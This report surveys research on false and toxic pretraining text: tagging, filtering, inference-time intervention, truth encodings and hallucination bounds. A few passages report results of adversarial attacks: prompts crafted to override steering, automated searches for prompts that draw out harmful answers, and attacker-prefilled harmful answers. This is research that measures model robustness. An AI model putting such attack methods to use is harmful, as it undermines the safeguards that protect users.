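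In the earlier example, 70 of 100 documents contain a popular error and 30 contain the correct statement. Suppose 30 of the documents carry the tag "reliable", and 27 of these are correct. The other 70 carry the tag "unreliable", and 3 of these are correct. A model that matches the frequencies within each group gives the correct statement a probability of 27/30, or 0.90, after the "reliable" tag and 3/70, or about 0.04, after the "unreliable" tag.

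Without a tag, the model must infer the kind of document from the text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this as

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{c} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)\, p(c \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. If that text gives no clue, the probability of the correct statement is $0.3 \times 0.90 + 0.7 \times 0.04$, or about 0.30, as in an untagged corpus.

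Deleting the 70 unreliable documents would also raise the probability to 0.90. On this one question, tagging is no better than removal, and it works only when the tag is present. Unlike removal, though, tagging lets the model learn other things from the 70 documents.

The loss above masks the tag, meaning that it covers the document's tokens but not the tag's. Including the tag would add a term, $-\log p_\theta(c)$, which would train the model to guess what kind of document comes next. The model doesn't need to learn this, because the developer supplies the tag. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) mask the tag because they found in early tests that training on it slightly reduced performance.

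### Tags compared with filtering

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, ran an early comparison of tagging and filtering. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters and tried to reduce toxic language, leaks of personal information and breaches of a Python style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training data. For tagging, the researchers put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of each one according to its score. For filtering, they removed the documents with the lowest average scores and repeated the rest to keep the number of training tokens the same.

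Tags reduced the average toxicity score of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was the best or second-best method on all three tasks, and it beat tags on code style. But for personal information and code style, it also moved the models' output furthest from GPT-3's, a distance the researchers used as a rough measure of general ability. Tags offered a good compromise on every task. On a passage-understanding test, the tagged models slightly outperformed models with standard training. They did worse on a coding test, where only filtering matched standard training on one of the two measures.

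Tagging was less effective when it began halfway through training, after a first half of standard training. The score for personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0018 with this approach and 0.0013 with tags throughout. Korbak and colleagues also mention that others reduced toxicity well by tagging only part of the pretraining data, so a builder may not need to label everything.

The training loss included the tags, which preceded every sentence, so the models also learned to produce tags and could have switched to "bad" halfway through an answer. According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), the sampling program prevents this for toxicity and personal information by setting the probability of both tags to zero after the initial "good" tag.

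### Junk text and the capacity for facts

A supporter of removal could object that tagged bad text still uses up a model's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this effect in *Physics of Language Models*, a separate paper in the same series as the maths study. They pretrained models from scratch on biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits of information about those people each model stored. With 100 exposures to each fact, models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

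The researchers then made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk, using biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million others, so large that the model had almost no chance of learning any of them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by as much as a factor of 20. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters would store about 5 million bits of useful information instead of 100 million. More training reduced the loss to a factor of 3 after 300 exposures and 1.3 after 1,000.

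When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, junk data reduced the knowledge stored at 100 exposures by a factor of 2 instead of 20. At 300 exposures, the models stored as much as models trained without junk had stored at 100. Nothing in the data explained what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a web address could serve the same purpose. Marking the junk also worked, but only when all of it shared one token. They consider this impractical because real junk comes from many websites.

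The junk was useless rather than false, and its effect depended on its type. Repeated biographies of only 1,000 people did not reduce the capacity for useful facts. A widely copied myth is more like this repetitive junk, so it should take up little capacity, and the main reason to worry about it is how often it appears.

### Web addresses as tags

Gao and colleagues tested tags on real web text by pretraining models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters from scratch. For the first 90% of training, they put the source's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. For the last 10%, which they call the cooldown, they left out the tags so that the models would also work without them.

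The main comparison used models with 1.6 billion parameters and ten multiple-choice benchmarks. After 160 billion tokens, the average score was 56.7% with tags and 55.7% with standard training. Standard training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the tags reduced the data needed by a third. The cooldown was essential, because a model trained only on tagged documents averaged 50.3% when tested without tags.

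The tag used at inference also affected accuracy. On a test of commonsense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no tag, 60.9% with the address of a trivia website, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. The Wikipedia address made the model's output less toxic.

When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, the average score was the same, 56.7%. The gain in efficiency therefore came from grouping documents by source, not from the names themselves, which makes it less clear that the model had learned which websites to trust. Readable names are still useful at inference, since a developer has to know which tag to choose.

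### When the tag is missing

Most users type a short question without a tag. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that training with tags can make a model worse on such prompts. They pretrained models from scratch on strings of symbols generated by artificial grammars. Each grammar had five levels with two possible sets of rules at each, which gave 32 combinations. The tag revealed the choice of rules at none, one, three or all five levels. Half of the training strings carried the tag.

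The researchers then gave the models the beginning of a string, without a tag, and measured how often they completed it grammatically.

| Levels revealed by the tag in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10-symbol prompt | 25-symbol prompt | 50-symbol prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

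With prompts of five symbols, the models trained on detailed tags failed almost completely. With longer prompts they recovered, and some did better than the untagged model. The equation from Castillo and colleagues helps explain this. A tag in training helps a model learn how each kind of text continues, $p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$, but gives it less practice in working out which kind it is reading, $p(c \mid x_{<t})$. Higuchi and colleagues checked this by using classifiers to try to recover the grammar from the models' internal activations. For short prompts, the classifiers were at about chance on the models with detailed tags. Average prediction loss improved only when the tag was present at inference, and measurements of calibration error supported the same conclusion.

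This is a serious drawback for truthfulness, because a model trained with reliability tags might be worse at recognising unreliable text that is untagged. The problem may be smaller outside the artificial grammars. Higuchi and colleagues also mixed tagged and untagged strings throughout training instead of ending with a cooldown. Gao and colleagues had better results with a cooldown than with mixing, although they did not test for this weakness.

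### Tags that the prompt cannot override

Even when a developer supplies the tag, it is only a small part of the text the model reads, so a long and persuasive prompt could outweigh it. Castillo and colleagues therefore moved the tag out of the text into a separate channel. One part of their model reads a description of the passage to come, and the part that writes the text can use this description but cannot change it.

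Their descriptions are much more detailed than a pair of tags. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features, and combined the features into 844 units that describe a passage's content. They then pretrained a model with about 3 billion parameters from scratch on passages marked with these units. To make the model rely on the descriptions, they also spliced together pieces of different documents, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next.

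The researchers then steered the model towards a chosen concept and added text to the prompt designed to remove the concept from the answer. When an automated search found this text, the new model kept 88–92% of its original concept score, depending on the steering method. Two ordinary models of similar size, steered by an instruction in the prompt, kept 26% and 19%. A model fine-tuned to follow steering instructions, which is a fairer comparison, kept 85%. The difference was larger when an attacker with access to the model's internals optimised artificial prompt tokens. The new model then kept at least 81%, while two fine-tuned models kept 33–42%. Attacks that directly altered the new model's internal activations were much more successful.

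The method also takes a lot of computation. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much as pretraining itself. Their own model went through its data nearly ten times, and they think this is why it scored slightly lower on benchmarks than a comparable model. They tested whether a concept stayed in the answer, not whether the answer was true. A "reliable" tag in such a channel might keep working despite a misleading prompt, but nobody has trained a model with one.

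### Applying the results to truth

Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods among the undesirable content that models imitate, but none of their three tasks measures truth. Truth is probably harder to score. A scorer can usually recognise an insult from the sentence alone, but it cannot judge the sentence about the Orvane Tower that way, because that sentence's truth depends on the surrounding document.

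Tags based on the source avoid this difficulty because nobody has to judge individual claims, but they treat everything from one source alike. An error in a respected newspaper would carry the same tag as the accurate reports around it, so the model would learn to repeat the error when a developer asked for reliable text.

A model can avoid toxic language by writing almost anything else, but a truthful and informative answer requires the right fact. Tagging documents as reliable cannot supply that fact if none of them contain it. A model trained on a falsehood under a "bad" tag may also repeat it under a "good" one. Experiments on warning labels, discussed later in this report, address this possibility directly.

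The closest thing to a direct measurement in pretraining from scratch is the TruthfulQA score in the experiment with web addresses. It was 35.2% after standard training and 38.5% with tags. However, it also rose to 37.8% in a model trained on 50% more text, and in another trained on documents selected for higher quality. With 817 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 0.7-point advantage of tags over either alternative could easily be chance. Each score also comes from a single training run and from multiple-choice questions, where a model can gain by favouring certain wordings.

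## The case for keeping bad text unlabelled

Labels and corrections require someone to decide which statements are false. Those who would leave bad text unlabelled argue that a model can learn much of the difference between true and false statements by itself, because unreliable text differs from reliable text in its style, its sources and the other claims around it. A model trained on plenty of bad text in its original context should then have a clear internal concept of it, which later training can use to steer the model away from producing it. If the bad text were deleted, the model might form only a vague concept, which would be less useful for later training.

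The strongest experiment supporting this view concerns toxic language. Researchers studying truth have also found that models learn to separate true statements from false ones without labels, but it is less clear what that separation reflects.

### Why a rare concept is hard to isolate

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in that space. A model learns more concepts than the space has dimensions, so some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Pushing the activations along one direction then also moves them along any direction that overlaps with it.

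Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define the entanglement of a concept as its overlap with whichever other concept is closest:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of concept $i$. The value is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. For example, three concepts spread evenly in two dimensions each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move to within 20° of each other and the third stays as far from both as it can, the third drops to about 0.17 and the other two rise to 0.94. One concept can therefore become easier to isolate at the expense of others.

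To test whether a concept's frequency affects how entangled it is, Li and colleagues generated data from three artificial sources, each with four sequences, and treated the 12 sequences as concepts. They trained models with only four dimensions and varied how much data one source contributed. When that source was rare, its sequences were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8.

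By analogy, a model trained on a heavily filtered corpus may represent toxicity along the same direction as common, harmless concepts, so suppressing toxicity would damage them too.

### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Li and colleagues then pretrained OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch on mixtures of 4chan posts and C4, a web corpus whose makers had filtered out most toxic content. Every mixture contained the same amount of C4. The share of 4chan posts rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. The researchers trained two models on each mixture.

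The 4chan posts did little harm to general ability. Among checkpoints trained on the same number of tokens, MMLU accuracy was 31.2% with no 4chan data, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. The models also became steadily better at judging whether a statement was toxic.

The researchers tested whether toxicity was more clearly represented inside the model by using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from the model's activations. They ran 8,960 statements with human toxicity ratings through the models and trained a linear probe on each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens. On average, the probes were more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained with none (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points). The gain was small, but the number of heads with especially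 accurate probes also rose, and steering relies on those heads.

The model trained with 4chan data also had more training text overall. Adding the same amount of non-toxic forum posts to another model's training data would have shown how much of the gain came from toxic content and how much from extra informal writing.

### How inference-time intervention works

The main treatment that the researchers applied after pretraining was inference-time intervention, which changes a model's activations while it writes and needs no retraining. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, had originally developed it for truthfulness. It starts from a few hundred question-and-answer pairs marked true or false, and has four steps:

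1. Run the model on each pair and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. Train a linear probe on each head to separate true answers from false ones. Keep the $K$ heads whose probes are most accurate on pairs held back from training.
3. For each of these heads, find the direction $\theta_h$ from the average output for false answers to the average output for true ones. Measure the standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of the head's output along that direction.
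4. While the model writes, shift the output $a_h$ of each chosen head at every token:

$$a_h' = a_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. If it is too high, the model answers "I have no comment" more often, which is truthful but useless.

In LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, the best probe separated true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy, but only about 32% of the model's own answers were truthful. The model's activations therefore contained information that its answers did not reflect. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the intervention raised the TruthfulQA score for answers that were both true and informative from 32.5% to 65.1%.

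Other comparisons were less favourable. With only 5% of the TruthfulQA questions available, intervention raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%, but putting example answers in the prompt raised it to 49.5%. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the same directions improved multiple-choice accuracy only from 46.6% to 51.3%. Some of the larger gain on TruthfulQA may come from style, since Namjoo and colleagues found that classifiers trained on its answers learn cues such as negation.

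### Toxicity before and after treatment

To reduce toxicity, Li, Chen and colleagues chose 30 heads and shifted them away from toxic text at three strengths. They sampled 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and used an automatic scorer to rate the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100. They also measured the prediction loss on ordinary web text, which rises if a treatment damages the model. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan. Direct preference optimisation fine-tunes a model to prefer the better of two answers.

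| Treatment | Toxigen, C4 only | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, C4 only | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak intervention | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium intervention | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
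| Strong intervention | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after both were given any one of the treatments.

Comparing the two models at the same intervention strength slightly overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because medium and strong intervention raised its loss more than the clean model's. Loss is roughly equal when the 4chan model at medium strength is compared with the clean model at strong. In that comparison, the 4chan model did much better on Toxigen (8.19 compared with 19.82) but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 compared with 13.33). Preference optimisation provides better evidence,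 because it gave the 4chan model a large advantage on both tests with almost no difference in loss.

The benefit peaked when toxic text made up 10% of the pretraining data. Above that share, toxicity after intervention rose again but stayed below that of the clean model with the same intervention. With the two kinds of fine-tuning, the best share was 10% or 15%, depending on the test. Li and colleagues consider the best share specific to their small models and advise developers to find their own by experiment.

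They also compared their approach with tagging. A method from Prabhumoye and colleagues adds a toxicity score or a short description, such as "This is a non-toxic post", to the start of each training text. Models trained with these two tags scored 22.02 and 18.99 on Toxigen, and 28.32 and 30.09 on Real Toxicity Prompts. The unlabelled 4chan model with weak intervention did better on both benchmarks. But no tagged model was tested with intervention, so the comparison doesn't show whether labels help or hurt.

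A builder who keeps toxic text also takes a risk if the later treatment fails. Li and colleagues cite research in which post-training bypassed the mechanism behind toxic output without deleting it, and in which even innocent fine-tuning could bring it back. With the intervention switched off, their 4chan model has a Toxigen score of 49.50, compared with 41.40 for the clean model. With strong intervention, the 4chan model seemed to resist attack slightly better than the clean model. An automated search for prompts that draw out harmful answers succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests, compared with 46% for the clean model, but a gap of that size could be chance.

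Other researchers have found reasons to remove toxic text. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), deleting every toxic sentence, 3.39% of the corpus, significantly reduced the bias of small models and slightly harmed their performance. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) recommends cleaning the raw text before training, partly to make later alignment cheaper, but notes that this can weaken tone, sarcasm and emotional intensity. The BabyLM result is consistent with the 4chan experiment, in which the untreated models also became more toxic. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a corpus by the base model or by the assistant that developers make from it.

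### Why prediction rewards tracking truth

The news articles discussed earlier suggested that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. For example, a page that claims the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* calls this tendency the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. Because of it, a model can lower its loss by tracking how reliable a page is.

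The paper reduces this to a minimal training problem. Each example contains a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise a program picks both at random. Suppose a model has memorised every correct attribute. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is to give the correct second attribute a probability of about $\rho$. If it checks the first pair, it can be certain of the second attribute when the first was correct and spread its probability evenly when it was not. When there are very many possible attributes, checking lowers the loss on the second attribute by

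$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho).$$

The entropy of whether an example is true or false, using natural logarithms, is 0.69 when half the examples are false, 0.056 when 1% are false, and zero when all are true. Training on a cleaner corpus therefore rewards a model less for tracking truth.

Small models learned to encode truth even when very few of their training examples were false. The researchers trained one-layer models from scratch on 512 subjects, with 1% of examples false. Within about 1,000 batches the models had memorised the correct attributes, and they predicted them confidently even after a false first pair. After about 7,500 batches a linear truth encoding emerged abruptly, and around the same time the models began to lower their confidence after a false pair. The encoding took longer to emerge when fewer examples were false, but it still emerged at 0.1% and failed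 to emerge only at zero.

That result supports leaving some false text in the corpus, but it gives little reason to add more or even to oppose a moderate filter, since most filters probably leave more than one falsehood per thousand statements.

A simplified version of the model shows how the encoding can arise. After reading subject $x$ and attribute $y$, the model adds up what each contributes. If all the contributions have equal weight, the sum is

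$$(e_{s(y)} - e_x) + (u_{g(x)} - u_y).$$

Here $g(x)$ is the correct attribute for $x$, and $s(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to. The vectors $e$ represent tokens that the model reads, and the vectors $u$ represent tokens that it might predict. If the statement is true, then $s(y) = x$ and $g(x) = y$, so the sum is zero. If it is false, the sum has a squared length of 4. With unequal weights, the terms of a true statement cancel only partly. The model then rescales its activations to a standard length. Less remains from the first pair after a true statement, so the rescaling makes the prediction of the second attribute stronger. The rescaling also allows a linear classifier to separate true statements from false ones.

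### Tests on pretrained models

The paper also tested predictions of the hypothesis on Llama 3 8B, a Meta model pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers asked it to complete statements about which language a person speaks, after showing it similar statements. The probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. A linear classifier could separate true statements from false ones with more than 95% accuracy using activations from the middle and later layers. The researchers then shifted the activations in one layer from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones, much as inference-time intervention does. This tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false statements. The model had been using its truth encoding to follow the misleading context, and the shift partly reversed this.

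In a further test, the researchers examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from different points in its pretraining. They gave the model four statements in a row and measured how often it completed the last one correctly. They also measured how well a probe could detect whether the preceding statements were true, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUC |
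|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.759 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

In Pythia, knowledge of facts and the truth encoding developed together, without the sudden second phase seen in the small models. The researchers also found no evidence that rescaling created the encoding in Pythia, so the mechanism in large models may be different.

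A more serious limitation is that the toy setting defines truth as the attribute that most often accompanies a subject. Its errors are random, so no single error is common. In the earlier example, where 70 of 100 documents repeat the same mistake, this mechanism would presumably treat the mistake as the truth. The tests on Llama and Pythia do not rule this out, because their false statements use wrong attributes that people rarely write.

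### Reliable and unreliable authors

In the earlier paper *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that writers who tend to be truthful share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can group these writers into a "truthful persona", infer from the context whether such a writer produced the text, and continue it accordingly. The co-occurrence hypothesis makes fewer assumptions, since it would hold even if true and false statements were identical in style.

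Joshi and colleagues tested their idea on TruthfulQA. A probe on Alpaca's activations could predict, before the model had written anything, whether its answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 65%. The activations came only from the question, so the probe was probably detecting the question's style or a false premise in it.

The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions. On the remaining 164, which concerned unrelated facts, the share of answers that human graders rated truthful rose from 31.7% to 58.0%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia brought no gain, so practice at answering questions does not explain the improvement. The researchers note that a habit of answering "no" might explain it, because many of the questions contain a false premise. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another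 benchmark, the truthful share rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error.

To link the effect to pretraining data, the researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one, and every equation began with its author's name. In one dataset, some authors were usually right about all the operators and others were usually wrong about all of them. In the other, each author was right about a different set of operators. The researchers then tested the models on authors paired with an operator the models had never seen them use. Models trained on the first dataset predicted true answers for reliable authors and false answers for unreliable ones. Models trained on the second showed no such pattern and tended to predict false answers even for the most truthful author.

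Probes on a model of the first kind could recover both the true and false answers to an equation, whichever type of author came first. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model more truthful, since fine-tuning only has to change which answer the model picks. This is the paper's most useful finding for those who would leave false text in the corpus. However, these models had seen plenty of true answers, and the researchers expect no such generalisation in contexts where the training data contains no true statements.

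The hypothesis is also compatible with using labels. Joshi and colleagues point out that a few annotated statements, such as those from fact-checking websites, could help a model group the rest.

### What is true and what sounds true

Any of these mechanisms could lead a model to track plausibility instead of truth, since most false statements in the experiments also sound wrong. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed a test that distinguishes the two. They first showed a model obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", each with the correct verdict. The model then had to judge either a claim that sounds false but is true, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", or a common misconception. The earlier verdicts are consistent with both truth and plausibility, so the model's verdict on the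 last claim shows which one it is tracking.

The researchers applied this test to successive checkpoints of two families of open models, OLMo3 and Apertus. The models switched back and forth between judging what is true and judging what sounds true, while their accuracy on common benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues' clearest numbers come from a different test, in which the correct answer to a sum competes with an obvious pattern in the preceding answers. OLMo3-32B scored 81% on it after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings on tests of this type but did not remove them.

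This result may not conflict with the fairly steady rise of the truth signal in Pythia, because the false statements in the Pythia test were also implausible, and a probe that had learned plausibility could have scored just as well. A model may also have a good truth encoding but not use it when the prompt suggests a simpler rule, so the result doesn't prove that truth encodings disappear. It does weaken the assumption that one will always be available for later training to use.

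When pretraining stops may also matter. Wen and colleagues gave the same post-training to two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one that had done well on their tests and one that had done badly. When an attacker wrote the start of a harmful answer for the model, the better checkpoint was much more robust (53% compared with 21%). They suspect that the data in each stretch of pretraining determines which rule the model follows. In a small continued-pretraining experiment, they selected data that made a model's behaviour on the arithmetic test stable in whichever direction they chose, but they have not tried this with truthfulness.

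### From toxic text to false text

Li, Chen and colleagues mention dishonest content among the material that model builders usually exclude, but they tested only toxicity and left other features to later work. The analogy between toxic and false text is most convincing when the false text looks unreliable. A conspiracy website has its own vocabulary and tone, and its false claims appear together, much as toxic posts do on 4chan. A model could learn to recognise such pages without labels, and later training could then suppress that style of writing.

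The case for leaving bad text unlabelled is much weaker when false text looks like everything else. More copies of the blogger's sentence about the Orvane Tower would not give a model a clearer idea of falsehood, because the same sentence was true in 1962. More copies of a mistake in a respected newspaper would not help either, because the style and the neighbouring claims suggest that it is true. A model that relied on those cues would be more confident in the error.

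Toxic and false text also differ in their effect on a model's knowledge. Adding toxic posts left the OLMo models' general knowledge roughly unchanged, because insults do not take probability away from true claims the way false claims did in the dose experiments. Intervention can help a model choose the right answer from among those it has learned, but it cannot supply an answer that appeared too rarely in the corpus for the model to learn. Nobody has yet repeated the 4chan experiment with false documents, so its figure of 10% is no guide to how much falsehood a corpus should contain.

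If a developer keeps false text unlabelled, these mechanisms are a reason to keep documents whole. A document's style, date and neighbouring claims indicate that a claim is false, as a label would. Software that strips them out, or breaks pages into isolated sentences, leaves the false claim in the corpus but removes the evidence against it.

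## The case for teaching truthfulness after pretraining

A fourth group of researchers thinks that the later stages of training matter more than whether false text in the corpus is removed, labelled or left alone. They cite a mathematical result implying that a model trained on an error-free corpus would still make false statements. They also argue that popular benchmarks reward guessing, and that a small amount of later training can greatly improve accuracy once pretraining has supplied the facts.

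### Errors from an error-free corpus

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The model could make these errors without any false web page in its training data, because it had learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like, and any date fits that pattern.

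Their proof that such errors should be expected compares writing statements with judging whether they are valid. It divides a set of plausible statements into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. A base model gives each statement $x$ a probability $\hat{p}(x)$, and its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the total probability it gives to $E$. The proof assumes that the training text contains only valid statements.

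Now set a quiz. Half of its statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from $E$. The language model serves as the judge: a statement counts as accepted if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|E|$ and as rejected otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this the "Is-It-Valid" problem. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of quiz statements that the judge gets wrong, then

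$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small.

The bound follows from counting the judge's two kinds of mistake:

1. Suppose the judge accepts a share $a$ of all the errors. Each accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model writes accepted errors with a probability of at least $a$.
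2. Suppose the judge rejects a share $b$ of the valid statements, weighted by how often they occur. A calibrated model then gives rejected statements a total probability of about $b$. Valid statements can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, because there are $|V|$ of them at most and none has a probability above $1/|E|$. The rest goes to errors.
3. Errors therefore receive at least $a + b - |V|/|E| - \delta$. Each half of the quiz counts equally, so the judge's overall error rate is $(a+b)/2$, and $a+b$ is twice that rate.

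For example, if the judge gets 10% of the quiz wrong, errors outnumber valid statements by 1,000 to 1, and $\delta$ is 0.01, then the model's error rate is at least 18.9%. The proof applies to any model that learns the distribution of a corpus, whether or not it predicts one token at a time.

A model can do badly on the quiz because it is badly suited to the task. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered either 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem at length before answering, counts letters reliably. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, cleaner text would not have fixed V3's error. Birthdays, by contrast, are hard because there is no pattern to learn.

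### The singleton rate

If a person never appeared in the training data, the data gives a model no basis for favoring one date over another, and the judge does no better than chance. So if 20% of the quiz concerns such people, the judge gets about 10% of the quiz wrong, and doubling this gives an error rate of about 20%.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often people missing from a corpus would come up in further text. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthdays appear only once. The chance that the next such statement from the same source would concern somebody new is then about 20%. The method uses facts that appear exactly once because they indicate how many others the sample narrowly missed. Their share of the sample is the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$.

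Kalai and colleagues combine the two ideas. In their model of arbitrary facts, every question $c$ has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and a set $E_c$ of wrong ones. With a probability of at least 99%, any algorithm trained on $N$ examples produces a model for which

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

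This is the source of their much-quoted rule that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The rule is an approximation for large samples. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the second term subtracts only about half a percentage point, but the third subtracts nearly 12 points when $N$ is a million and 1.5 points when it is 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate only slightly above the singleton rate, so the bound could not be much higher.

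The theorem builds on an earlier one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which covers text written without a prompt and leaves out expressions of ignorance. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. If half of all such facts in a corpus appeared only once, a calibrated model would make up about half of the lunch facts it wrote. But they found no statistical reason for a model to invent the kinds of facts that usually appear several times, such as the titles of published articles. Models do invent article titles, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

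### What the theorem leaves open

Calibration is the theorem's most important assumption. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem does not apply to it because it does not imitate the training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate; only base models must. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a finished assistant should be poorly calibrated to the training text. An assistant that abstains when unsure could still report accurate confidence in its answers.

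Pretraining is designed to reward a model for imitating its corpus. The model has to stop imitating it at some point, which is a good reason to teach truthfulness after pretraining.

The bound is conservative because it assumes error-free text, and real corpora should lead to more errors. For the same reason, the theorem cannot show how many errors a builder would prevent by deleting false documents. Kalai and colleagues do not formally treat errors copied from false text, which affect different questions from those the bound covers. In the earlier 70-to-30 example, the fact is not a singleton, yet a model that matches the corpus is usually wrong. The theorem proves that cleaning a corpus is not enough, but it does not prove that cleaning is useless.

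The theorem does allow for admissions of ignorance in the corpus. The 2026 article rejects the idea that removing errors and adding abstentions would resolve most hallucinations. An extension of the birthday example suggests why. Add 1,000 statements that somebody's birthday is unknown to the 1,000 that give a date. The singleton rate falls from 20% to 10%, but a model that imitates this corpus also abstains half the time. Its errors, at 10% of all responses, are still 20% of the dates it gives. The model needs to abstain when it does not know the answer itself, but the abstentions in the corpus reflect what their writers did not know. A later section considers whether training text designed for the purpose can teach this better.

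### Grading that rewards guessing

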